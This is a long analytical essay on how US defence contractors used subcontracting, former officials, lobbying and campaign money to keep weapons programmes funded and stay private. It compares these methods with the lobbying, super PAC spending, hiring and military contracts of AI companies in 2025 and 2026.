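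The F-35 fighter has fewer suppliers than the B-1 had. Lockheed Martin's *Economic Impact* gives their number as 1,900 in one place and 1,650 in another, and claims more than 290,000 jobs in 49 states and Puerto Rico. Between April and June 2026, fifteen governors, five of them Democrats, wrote letters supporting the aircraft, which the programme's website publishes. Greg Abbott (2026), the governor of Texas, asked Congress to buy 85 jets in 2027. Mike DeWine of Ohio made the same request in an almost identical paragraph, which suggests that their offices worked from a common draft. These are some of the governors' figures:

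| State | Suppliers | Jobs claimed | Yearly economic effect claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 141 | 49,000 | $10 billion |
| Ohio | 391 | 15,300 | $2.9 billion |
| Oregon | 18 | 4,800 | $670 million |
| North Carolina | 29 | 3,800 | $375 million |
| South Carolina | 13 | 1,700 | $167 million |

The number of suppliers in a state is a poor guide to how much money the state receives. Texas has about a third as many suppliers as Ohio but three times as many jobs, because Lockheed assembles the aircraft there.

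The job figures are generous too. In 2014 Lockheed claimed that the F-35 would sustain 125,000 jobs in 46 states, of which only 32,500 were direct (Los Angeles Times, *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says*, 2014). In *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn’t Working Anymore* (2014), the arms-industry critic William Hartung thought the total was about twice too high and estimated that over half the jobs were in Texas and California. The consultancy AeroDynamic Advisory puts the programme's current economic value at $72 billion a year, of which $34 billion is direct activity and $38 billion is assumed knock-on activity.

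A count of subcontracted jobs may also overstate their value to a district. Park, Zhou and Zubairy (2025) found in *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* that subcontracts move a substantial share of defence money away from the regions that win the main contracts. They also found that subcontracts create fewer jobs than main contracts, even among companies of similar size in the same industry, because subcontracting relationships are less stable.

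### Whether local contracts change votes

Most statistical studies have not found that members of Congress with contracts at home generally support weapons more than similar members without them, which is evidence against political engineering working reliably. Thorpe acknowledges this in *The American Warfare State* but presents evidence of a narrower effect. The best-known sceptical work is Kenneth Mayer's *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991). Sceptics argue that members' broader opinions about defence explain most of their votes, and that contractors choose most suppliers for business reasons.

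Voters' opinions can also lead members of Congress to vote as contracts would. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, estimated that public support for a military build-up added almost $17 billion to the Pentagon's 1982 budget. A member who voted for a bomber that year may have been responding to constituents' fear of the Soviet Union, whether or not a local factory made parts for the plane.

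In *Congress and Defense Spending*, Rundquist and Carsey studied military contracts rather than members' votes. They compared where the contracts went between 1963 and 1995 with states' representation on the defence committees, and concluded that politics did affect the distribution, but in a more complicated way than earlier theories supposed. A link between committee seats and contracts is hard to interpret because members from states with large arms industries want those seats in the first place. Ten states received 75% of the money, so it was far less spread out than the lists of suppliers suggest.

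Thorpe's explanation reconciles much of this evidence. Earlier studies treated a dollar of defence money as equally important everywhere, and most lacked data on subcontracts. Thorpe traced contracts to subcontractors and accounted for how much each local economy had besides defence work. She found that members of Congress pressed for military spending when their districts depended heavily on it. A plant with 500 workers matters more in a rural district with few other employers than in Los Angeles. By this account, a company gains little from placing a small order in every state and more from becoming a major employer in a few places that lack alternatives.

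Studies of floor votes in Congress may also understate what contractors gain. Jarvis (2001), in *The Phantom Menace*, argued that members vote along party lines on the floor because opponents can use those votes against them, and that local interests and donations matter more in less visible work, such as sponsoring bills.

The clearest failure of these methods was the campaign to keep building the F-22 fighter. In 2009 the Pentagon wanted to stop at 187 aircraft. Lockheed's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Jobs, Jobs, Jobs* that continuing would preserve 90,000 to 95,000 jobs, and that companies in 44 states made the parts. More than 200 members of the House, 44 senators and 12 governors signed letters in support. In July the Senate voted 58 to 40 to end production. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee from both parties led the effort to end it, and Republicans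 who wanted lower spending offset Democrats from states with F-22 plants. At least some senators were evidently willing to sign a letter but not to vote for more aircraft. Lockheed also had less at stake than its suppliers because it was building the F-35 as well.

Congress also ended work on a second engine for the F-35, though much of the work would have been near the Ohio district of the Speaker of the House, John Boehner. In July 1989, when some members were trying to cancel the B-2 bomber, its maker Northrop released data showing work in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. The Air Force had planned to buy 132 of the bombers but received 21, after the end of the Cold War removed much of the need for them.

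But several programmes survived against the Pentagon's wishes. Spinney notes that Dick Cheney, as defence secretary, struggled to stop the F-14 fighter and the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Cheney did end production of the F-14, but Congress saved the V-22, which the Marines still fly. Hartung cites the M-1 tank and the Global Hawk drone as later examples. Political engineering seems to work best on programmes that are small relative to the whole budget, where few members of Congress from outside the affected districts care enough to fight.

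### Hiring former officials

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts deal with. A company that hires a former official gains someone who understands how the department makes decisions and knows the people who make them. It may also benefit from officials still in government, since anyone hoping for a job there has a reason not to offend the company.

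GAO, the federal audit agency, reported in 2021 that 14 large contractors had employed about 1,700 former senior and procurement officials of the Defense Department in 2019. The figure shows how common the practice is but not what these people did, and most such moves are legal. *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door* (2026) identifies the Pentagon office that sets procurement policy as the most common route into industry, ahead of the offices that sign individual contracts. Staff of the congressional defence committees are also valuable to contractors. Hartung and Semler's *Profits of War* describes a newer route, from the Pentagon to venture capital firms that invest in military technology.

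The clearest example of the harm was a procurement scandal in 2003. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a deal worth more than $20 billion to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing while she was arranging a job there. Boeing, which already employed her daughter and son-in-law, hired her. Druyun admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than was appropriate as a parting gift to Boeing, and she went to prison for nine months. Boeing's finance director also went to prison, the government abandoned the lease, and in 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this matter and an unrelated one.

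One case cannot show the practice's usual effect, so economists have looked at share prices. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, in *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), studied announcements of senior appointments at the Defense Department under six administrations. A company's share price tended to rise when one of its people went into the Pentagon. It also tended to rise when a company hired a former official, but that result was weaker. Investors seem to have valued having one of the company's people in office more than hiring a former official.

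*The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) found that companies with politically connected directors received larger defence contracts when the budget suddenly grew after the attacks of September 2001. It describes a similar pattern for companies that lobbied or gave to campaigns.

The rival explanation is that companies hire former officials for their expertise. Someone who has spent twenty years testing radar knows which designs fail, and a contractor that hires that person may make a better radar. The public gains from this, especially where the rules are so complicated that a newcomer could not bid without such help. Contractors with former officials on their boards have also tended to earn smaller excess profits than other contractors, which is hard to explain if those officials are there mainly to extract favours.

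*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, separates the value of access from the value of expertise by tracking lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. Their revenue fell by about 24% when that senator left office, though their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had been paying partly for access. The other 76% could reflect expertise, reputation or contacts with other people. The study covered lobbyists in general, and engineers or test pilots who join contractors are probably selling more knowledge and less access.

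Hiring former officials helps a company only for a short time, because their contacts retire and new administrations bring in different people. Laws also restrict former officials from contacting their old departments, and for many senior officials the restriction lasts a year or two. Former officials may even weaken the company's case if the public learns who is paying them. *Officers Advocating for More F-35s Often Had Financial Stakes*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says that retired officers who publicly urged the government to buy more of the aircraft were often far from impartial.

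### Lobbying and campaign money

The arms industry spent over $139 million on lobbying in 2023 and paid 904 lobbyists, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024). Over ten years it spent nearly $1.3 billion. The 2023 sum was about 3 cents for every $100 that the Pentagon spent on contracts that year, so lobbying would pay for itself even if it raised that spending only slightly.

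Many of the lobbyists are former public servants, which makes it hard to separate lobbying from the revolving door. At least 97 former members of Congress lobbied for the largest defence companies between 2003 and 2014. According to a book review in The American Conservative, about two-thirds of defence lobbyists come from the Pentagon. That may be too high, since in an earlier count 65% had worked anywhere in public service.

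Contractors' campaign money goes mostly to the legislators who decide on defence spending. When Northrop Grumman won the contract for the B-21 bomber in October 2015, the Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that the company and its employees had given $4.6 million to the campaigns and political committees of 224 lawmakers, or about $20,500 each. One of the committees involved had added $100 million to the $197 million that the Air Force requested for the bomber in 2012. This is weak evidence that the money won Northrop the contract, because the competing team, Boeing and Lockheed, also gave generously. Rivals' contributions can cancel each other out when they compete for a contract, but all of them gain if the total budget rises.

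Ağca and Igan's study is a better test because companies could not have started lobbying in anticipation of the spending increase that followed the September 2001 attacks. Contracts rose by 47% at companies that lobbied and by 11% at those that did not, according to a summary on the economics site ProMarket. A typical company with $1.9 million of contracts before the attacks gained about $660,000 more if it lobbied. At a profit margin of 8%, that extra revenue would yield about $53,000 a year in profit, less than the cost of a good lobbyist.

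According to the study's abstract, the data cannot prove that lobbying caused the increase. Companies that lobby may differ from others in ways that also help them win contracts, such as being more ambitious or having better products. But the increase came mainly at companies with limited ability to do the work efficiently, and on contracts that received less scrutiny. Favouritism would explain that pattern, but better products would not.

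Economists have also compared companies that donated to narrow election winners with companies that donated to narrow losers. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Each additional narrow winner a company had backed made it about 2% more likely to receive a government contract. The effect is small, but this method gives better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison.

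Money has been much harder to connect with votes. Fleisher (1993), in *PAC Contributions and Congressional Voting on National Defense*, notes that earlier studies found ideology to be a powerful influence on members' defence votes. Donors also tend to give to members who already agree with them, so a link between money and votes would be weak evidence that the money changed the votes. Davis (2014), in *Politics and Defense Capabilities*, describes a case that no study of votes would detect. A Texas congressman on the House Armed Services Committee inserted a $2.6 million no-bid contract for a small company into a $461 billion defence spending bill. Five weeks after Congress approved the bill, he received $24,000 from the company for his re-election campaign. Both denied any connection, and Davis says the congressman broke no law.

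Lobbying is less effective against a broad political agreement. The industry's trade association spent more than two years warning that the automatic cuts in a 2011 budget law would eliminate a million jobs. Hartung wrote in 2014 that most of the cuts were going ahead and that the job losses had not happened.

### Keeping a programme funded and keeping a company private

Most of this evidence is about whether the government kept buying a weapon. Buying a weapon and nationalising its maker are separate decisions, so the evidence doesn't explain why the makers stayed private, though people often cite it that way. Britain nationalised its aircraft industry in 1977 and kept ordering aircraft from it, while the US government stopped buying the F-22 and left Lockheed private.

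Members of Congress defend a local factory because of its jobs, and those jobs need not disappear if the state buys the factory. Widely spread jobs can even lead to nationalisation. In the 1970s, members from the north-east wanted the government to take over their region's bankrupt railways because the region would otherwise lose its trains and the jobs. Political engineering therefore protects a company's owners only where legislators believe that state ownership would harm their districts.

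The timing also makes it less likely that the contractors' methods were the main reason they avoided nationalisation. The Senate committee's plan for state arms factories failed in 1936, when no aircraft maker had suppliers in 48 states. The B-1 campaign, which Kotz describes as a model for later lobbying, began almost forty years later. Contractors were well established in Washington by the time Galbraith proposed in 1969 that the government buy them, but his plan had so little support in either party that they hardly needed to oppose it.

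Economists have measured how lobbying affects contracts, but nobody can measure its effect on ownership in the same way because Congress has not held a series of votes on buying the big contractors. A few cases suggest that lobbying can matter when the decision is close. Supporters of the 1971 loan guarantee for Lockheed, which passed the House by only three votes, relied heavily on the argument that it would save jobs at the company and its suppliers. Without the loans, the government might have had to take over Lockheed's military work. British ship-repair companies fought the 1977 nationalisation law hard, and the government dropped them from the bill to get it through Parliament. But private electricity companies lobbied hard against the Tennessee Valley Authority in the 1930s and still lost their business in Tennessee.

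The Lockheed case suggests an indirect link between the two outcomes. The methods kept programmes funded, which made insolvency, a common trigger for federal takeovers, less likely.

The revolving door may have had a subtler effect on what officials considered reasonable. Murray Weidenbaum, the economist who rejected Galbraith's remedy, had once worked for Boeing. People who move between companies and government are likely to see private ownership as normal. But most American politicians without such careers thought the same, so the revolving door probably reinforced an existing belief.

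Low profits are a more convincing explanation. Lockheed's aircraft division had sales of $30.3 billion in 2025, and Lockheed Martin's *Where Does a Dollar Go?* (2026) reports that 59% went to suppliers and materials, 25% to employees and 4% to shareholders. A state owner would still have to pay the suppliers and employees, so it could save at most the shareholders' 4%, or about $1.2 billion a year. If it borrowed at 4% to buy the division for about $30 billion, roughly one year's sales, the interest would use up that saving. At a higher price, the government would gain nothing unless it also ran the factories better. The Hoover Institution makes the related point that warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles need large factories and yield thin margins.

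The Pentagon also had less need to own companies it could already control as their main customer. Ownership would have let the government appoint directors, but it would also have made it responsible for layoffs and losses. *The Many Lines of Defense* describes American weapons buying as a shifting balance among companies, military services and legislators. Each had something to lose from nationalisation. For example, the services would have lost the ability to make companies bid against each other, and legislators would have lost a source of campaign money.

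Regulated profits and the state's power as the main buyer probably explain more of the contractors' survival as private companies than lobbying, hiring and subcontracting do. The lack of a major party that favoured nationalisation mattered at least as much. Events in 2025 and 2026 fit this view. The industry had 904 lobbyists, but the administration still took a stake in L3Harris's missile business and restricted contractors' dividends. Lobbying, hiring and subcontracting mainly influence Congress, which did not have to approve either measure.

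AI companies can hire lobbyists and former officials quickly, but the government neither limits their profits nor buys most of what they sell. If they copied only the arms makers' political methods, they would leave out the concessions that gave Washington less reason to take over the arms makers.

### What the methods cost the public

Spinney's figures for military aircraft suggest what this cost. Adjusted for inflation, the Navy and Air Force budget for buying aircraft rose from $15 billion in 1976 to $43 billion in 1985, then fell to $26 billion in 1989. Over the same fourteen years, the two services' fleet grew by only 94 aircraft, from 15,017 to 15,111, and the average aircraft became five years older. Some of the extra money bought aircraft that were much more capable than the old ones. But the Pentagon also paid more for each aircraft because it kept too many programmes going to build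 any of them at an efficient rate.

Companies with political influence may get easier terms as well. Ferris, Houston and Javakhadze (2019), in *It is a Sweetheart of a Deal*, checked federal contracts for four terms that favour the supplier. Companies that made larger political contributions had such terms more often, even after accounting for lobbying, bargaining power and the hiring of former officials. These terms shift risk from the company to taxpayers, which the contract's headline price does not show.

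Oversight suffers because the legislators who should question a programme often have the most to lose from ending it. In 2016 the Air Force kept most details of the B-21 secret but named seven of its subcontractors. POGO's *Business as Usual Building a New Bomber* matched them to members of the defence committees. BAE Systems, for instance, had its electronics plant in New Hampshire, and both of that state's senators sat on the Armed Services Committee. The Air Force was developing the aircraft under a contract that covered the maker's costs and added a fee, the kind that most needs sceptical supervision.

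Governors and legislators across the country supported the F-35 even when it was a decade late and had exceeded its cost limits several times. According to POGO, its test aircraft could perform all their tasks only 11% of the time. Without this political support the contractor might have lost the contract, even as a private company, and a state factory with as many workers in as many districts might well have kept it.

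## Lobbying, election spending and hiring by AI companies

In the past three years, AI companies have adopted most of the political methods that arms makers use. They pay lobbyists, hire former officials and seek military contracts, and they or their owners fund election campaigns. Most of this effort concerns regulation, export rules and data centres, and any protection it gives against nationalisation is a by-product.

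### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, published these figures for January to March 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million |
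| OpenAI | $1.0 million |

Meta and Google have long lobbied on advertising and social media, so only part of their spending concerns AI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

The other three companies are catching up. In the third quarter Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two, so its figure is not strictly comparable. Adding the first-half totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings Anthropic's spending for the first nine months to $5.6 million and OpenAI's to $3.75 million.

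These are small sums for such companies. At its third-quarter sales rate, Anthropic takes in $2.11 million about every 17 minutes. The five companies in the table spent $15.1 million in the first quarter, a yearly rate of about $60 million, less than half of what the arms industry spent on lobbying in 2023.

Alphabet had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter and Meta had 86, according to Fortune (2026). Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that these two companies, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in that quarter and 324 in the second, 30 of whom worked for two or more of the six. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Most of them also lobby on other subjects.

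Anthropic's third-quarter filing covered online safety for children, export controls, the electricity costs of data centres and an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence". OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests for its models, safety oversight, and permission under antitrust law to share information with competitors. Public ownership is not among these topics. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI for a Washington lobbying firm, told the Financial Times that companies cannot copy any one industry's methods because officials treat AI as part export-controlled technology, part infrastructure, part defence purchase and part liability problem like social media.

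Anthropic's experience in the second quarter shows how hard it is to tell whether lobbying works. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $2 million, much of it on export controls, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The lobbying did not prevent the department from restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it is unclear whether it helped to end the restrictions.

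### The rival election groups

Most of the election money from the companies and their owners goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which built a very large fund for the 2024 elections, attacked candidates who opposed that industry and supported friendly ones in both parties.

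Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override stricter state laws. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network also includes a non-profit, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First, the main group opposing Leading the Future, to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's political organisation, Public First Action, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is less direct. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave the group $25 million, which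 OpenAI describes as a personal donation.

The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million |
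| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Two of the 48 races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Other counts of the spending are lower, but they also show that supporters of regulation spent more than the industry's side. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) gives $44.4 million for supporters and $27.9 million for the industry's side.

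Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. More than 90% of House members who run for re-election usually keep their seats, so a group could match that record by picking sitting members at random. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

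Donors can still benefit from backing a likely winner, who may give them a hearing once in office. This influence operates mostly in primaries, which is bad for the public because few people vote in them and a candidate may never have to explain the money to the wider electorate.

### When the money backfired

Leading the Future opposed only one candidate, Alex Bores, a Democratic New York state legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. He was far behind in a crowded primary when the group chose him as its first target in November 2025. The attack helped his campaign, as Weigel (2025) reported at the time in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. In April 2026 Bores proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier AI companies to fund payments to the public. The group's campaign against regulation had therefore drawn more attention to a politician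 who wanted part of the companies' wealth.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour regulation had spent more than twice as much supporting him. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Lasher also had at least $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and was always the favourite. Lasher is not an obvious ally of the industry, as he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies.

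Other winning candidates have also disagreed with their donors on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported the kind of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

In November the group lost most of the close races it had entered. According to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, it and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The Republican candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, on whom American Mission had spent more than $500,000, also lost.

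These defeats came in a very bad year for Republicans, so they are weak evidence that the money did any harm. Campaign advertising is better evidence that a link to the industry had become a liability, because campaigns pay for advertisements they expect to work. ynet reports that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election. Another 387 attacked technology companies directly.

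In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when pollsters asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Many voters dislike the industry's influence, but few choose a candidate because of it, so a well-funded company could win a vote on a subject that gets little public attention, though a vote on who should own OpenAI would get more.

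The most direct backlash came from employees. The Brockmans had pledged a second $25 million to Leading the Future. After the Bores campaign, OpenAI staff objected in internal messages, which Semafor published. They warned that the group was damaging the company's reputation and could drive researchers to competitors such as Anthropic, Emarat Al Youm reports. In September, Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more because the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

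The Brockmans had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, which prompted a campaign for customers to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Arms makers rarely face this kind of backlash, since the public does not buy their products and their engineers have fewer employers to choose from. An AI company's staff are also one of the main reasons not to seize it, so political spending that drives them away weakens its protection against seizure.

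### Ties to one party

A company that gives to both parties can offend the one in power. When Leading the Future hired a Democratic strategist alongside a Republican one, someone familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that this was "a slap in the face", according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Giving mainly to one party is even riskier. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, including about $224 million for Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

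Nvidia's closeness to President Trump has brought it both benefits and political risks. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 Huang resigned after reports about personal conduct and possible Chinese espionage. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate him, and they did (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democratic senators have promised to investigate, and Nvidia has been looking for Democratic lobbyists.

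The president influenced who ran Nvidia, although the government owned no part of it. Shareholders who wanted Huang back may have welcomed this, but a company that accepts such help has little ground to complain if a later president objects to its chief executive. A president who feels entitled to choose a company's management has moved partway towards soft nationalisation.

### What changes in January 2027

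Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Their most immediate new power is to investigate, because committee chairs can demand documents and compel executives to testify without the president's consent. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, House Democrats have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to examine how the Pentagon's relationships with AI developers have affected its purchasing. Congress may therefore hold hearings in 2027 on contracts that companies won through political access in 2025.

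New laws are harder to pass because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats would have to persuade at least four Republicans, and overriding a veto would take many more in both houses. The industry can therefore block a bill by keeping a fairly small group of legislators on its side. Leading the Future's spokesman emphasised the 60-vote rule after the election.

That rule gives less protection against taxes, because Congress can pass many tax and spending measures by a simple majority under a special budget procedure. National Law Review reports that Democrats on the tax-writing committees have made taxes on AI and data centres a priority. With a Democratic president after 2028 and similar majorities, a cash tax on AI companies could pass without Republican votes. The Sanders fund would be harder to pass this way, because the procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget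 is incidental, and that might rule out the commission that would vote the fund's shares.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a strong safety law within months, partly because AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid angering Congress or the next president. That forecast looks optimistic, since Trump would have to sign the law and Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and data centres. Companies do, however, have an incentive to become more accommodating.

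In October, progressive Democrats in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if their share prices collapse. Federal takeovers have often begun as rescues, so a firm refusal would make nationalisation less likely but leave OpenAI's investors more exposed to bankruptcy. Such a refusal might not last, however. In September 2008 the House rejected the bank rescue, then approved a revised version four days later.

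The AI industry also spends money supporting Democrats. The New York Times found that the four largest AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans. Several members of the House Democrats' commission on AI have had support from rival industry-funded groups. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, one of the commission's co-chairs, win a primary, and Think Big endorsed another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer. But the commission's members do not all appear to share the industry's view. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reports that Frank Pallone, who also sits on the commission, has called for a freeze on building data centres.

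### Former officials, advisers and reserve officers

AI companies have recruited former senior national security officials. In June 2024, OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency until that February, to its board. In January 2026, Meta made Dina Powell McCormick its president. She had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and her husband is a Republican senator.

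Anthropic has sought ties with both parties. In August 2025 it set up an advisory council on national security whose members included Patrick Shanahan, an acting defence secretary under Trump, and the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat. In February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, to its board.

Two weeks after Liddell's appointment, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. This is only one case, and these advisers may have helped privately, but it is a clear example of connections failing when a company and a government disagree about something important. Hiring former officials can also link a company to their party. Anthropic had hired Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in President Biden's National Security Council, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser,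 criticised the company for its links with Biden's administration.

The companies also have a good security reason for such hires. Someone who has run a spy agency knows how foreign governments steal secrets, and AI laboratories need that knowledge to protect their model weights. Better security would weaken one of the main arguments for a government takeover, that private companies cannot protect their models. Such hires can still alarm customers. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's surveillance programmes, called Nakasone's appointment a betrayal.

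Some people work for an AI company and the government at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201. They included Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. The Army gains advice that it could not afford to buy. But an officer who advises on how the Army should use AI can shape demand for what his employer sells, even if he has no role in contracts.

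Federal law restricts these arrangements in several ways:

- Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case that they worked on personally and substantially.
- Senior civilian officials may not lobby their old department for a year after leaving.
- Generals and admirals may not lobby the Defense Department for one or two years, depending on their rank.
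- An official who ran a contract worth more than $10 million generally may not take pay from the contractor for a year.
- Reserve officers on duty may not take part in decisions that affect their civilian employer's finances.

The rules for former officials restrict contact with the government more than employment, so Nakasone could join OpenAI's board within months of leaving government as long as he did not lobby the Pentagon. Former officials can also advise colleagues on whom to call and what to say, though senior officers face stricter limits.

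Ties can run through political groups as well as companies. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the directors of the group Innovation Council Action include executives from Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent consultant who oversees Vance's relations with donors.

### Military contracts as protection

A military contract could protect an AI company by giving officials a reason to value its future work, as delayed production did for some oil companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The money was trivial for all four, but they could hope to gain officers who relied on their models and would argue against harming the companies.

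*US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had cleared models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies for its classified systems. Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, was not among them, although it says it was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September Pentagon officials were preparing to move all their classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

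Accepting the terms protected OpenAI less than this contrast suggests. The company avoided being designated a supply-chain risk and kept its military business, but good relations with one department do not prevent others from acting. The government still got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and the Federal Trade Commission sent demands for information to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The contracts also brought demands about the product. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. A military customer may reasonably ask for a tool that does what soldiers tell it, but the request affects how the company trains its models, a decision Anthropic refused to give up.

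Under a White House rule of December 2025, agencies buying language models must require them to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan", and should be able to end a contract if the supplier will not correct a breach. Suppliers may also have to disclose the instructions and filters that shape a model's answers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the Pentagon gave its own buyers standard clauses for this purpose in October 2026. The rule doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. Taxpayers have an interest in models that do not push a political line, but the officials who judge neutrality work for a president with political views of his own, and his successor may judge it differently.

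Anthropic lost its military work by refusing and, by its own account, billions of dollars of other business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Harris and Cho also describe a surge in public use of Claude after the dispute. Anthropic could withstand the losses because it sells so little to the government, whereas refusing would have ruined Lockheed.

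The military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report reproduced by Freedom Bunker. The officers who depended on Claude did not prevent the ban, which suggests that a contract creates less political support than a factory does. Few voters would lose their jobs if the Pentagon changed its AI supplier.

The Pentagon has little reason to seize a supplier it can replace, as its dispute with Anthropic suggested. A company worried about seizure should therefore want its competitors to have military contracts too, and should make it easy for the Pentagon to switch suppliers. This could lose the company sales, but it is better for the public than dependence on one company.

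### The effect on oversight

Critics argue that this influence weakens the institutions that should check the companies. Issue One describes an industry trying to "entrench itself within the very institutions charged with holding it accountable". Public Citizen calculated that the technology executives who met Trump in September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects connected with him. After the meeting, Trump said the industry should police itself. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED she thinks Leading the Future's real aim was to frighten legislators out of raising AI safety at all, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

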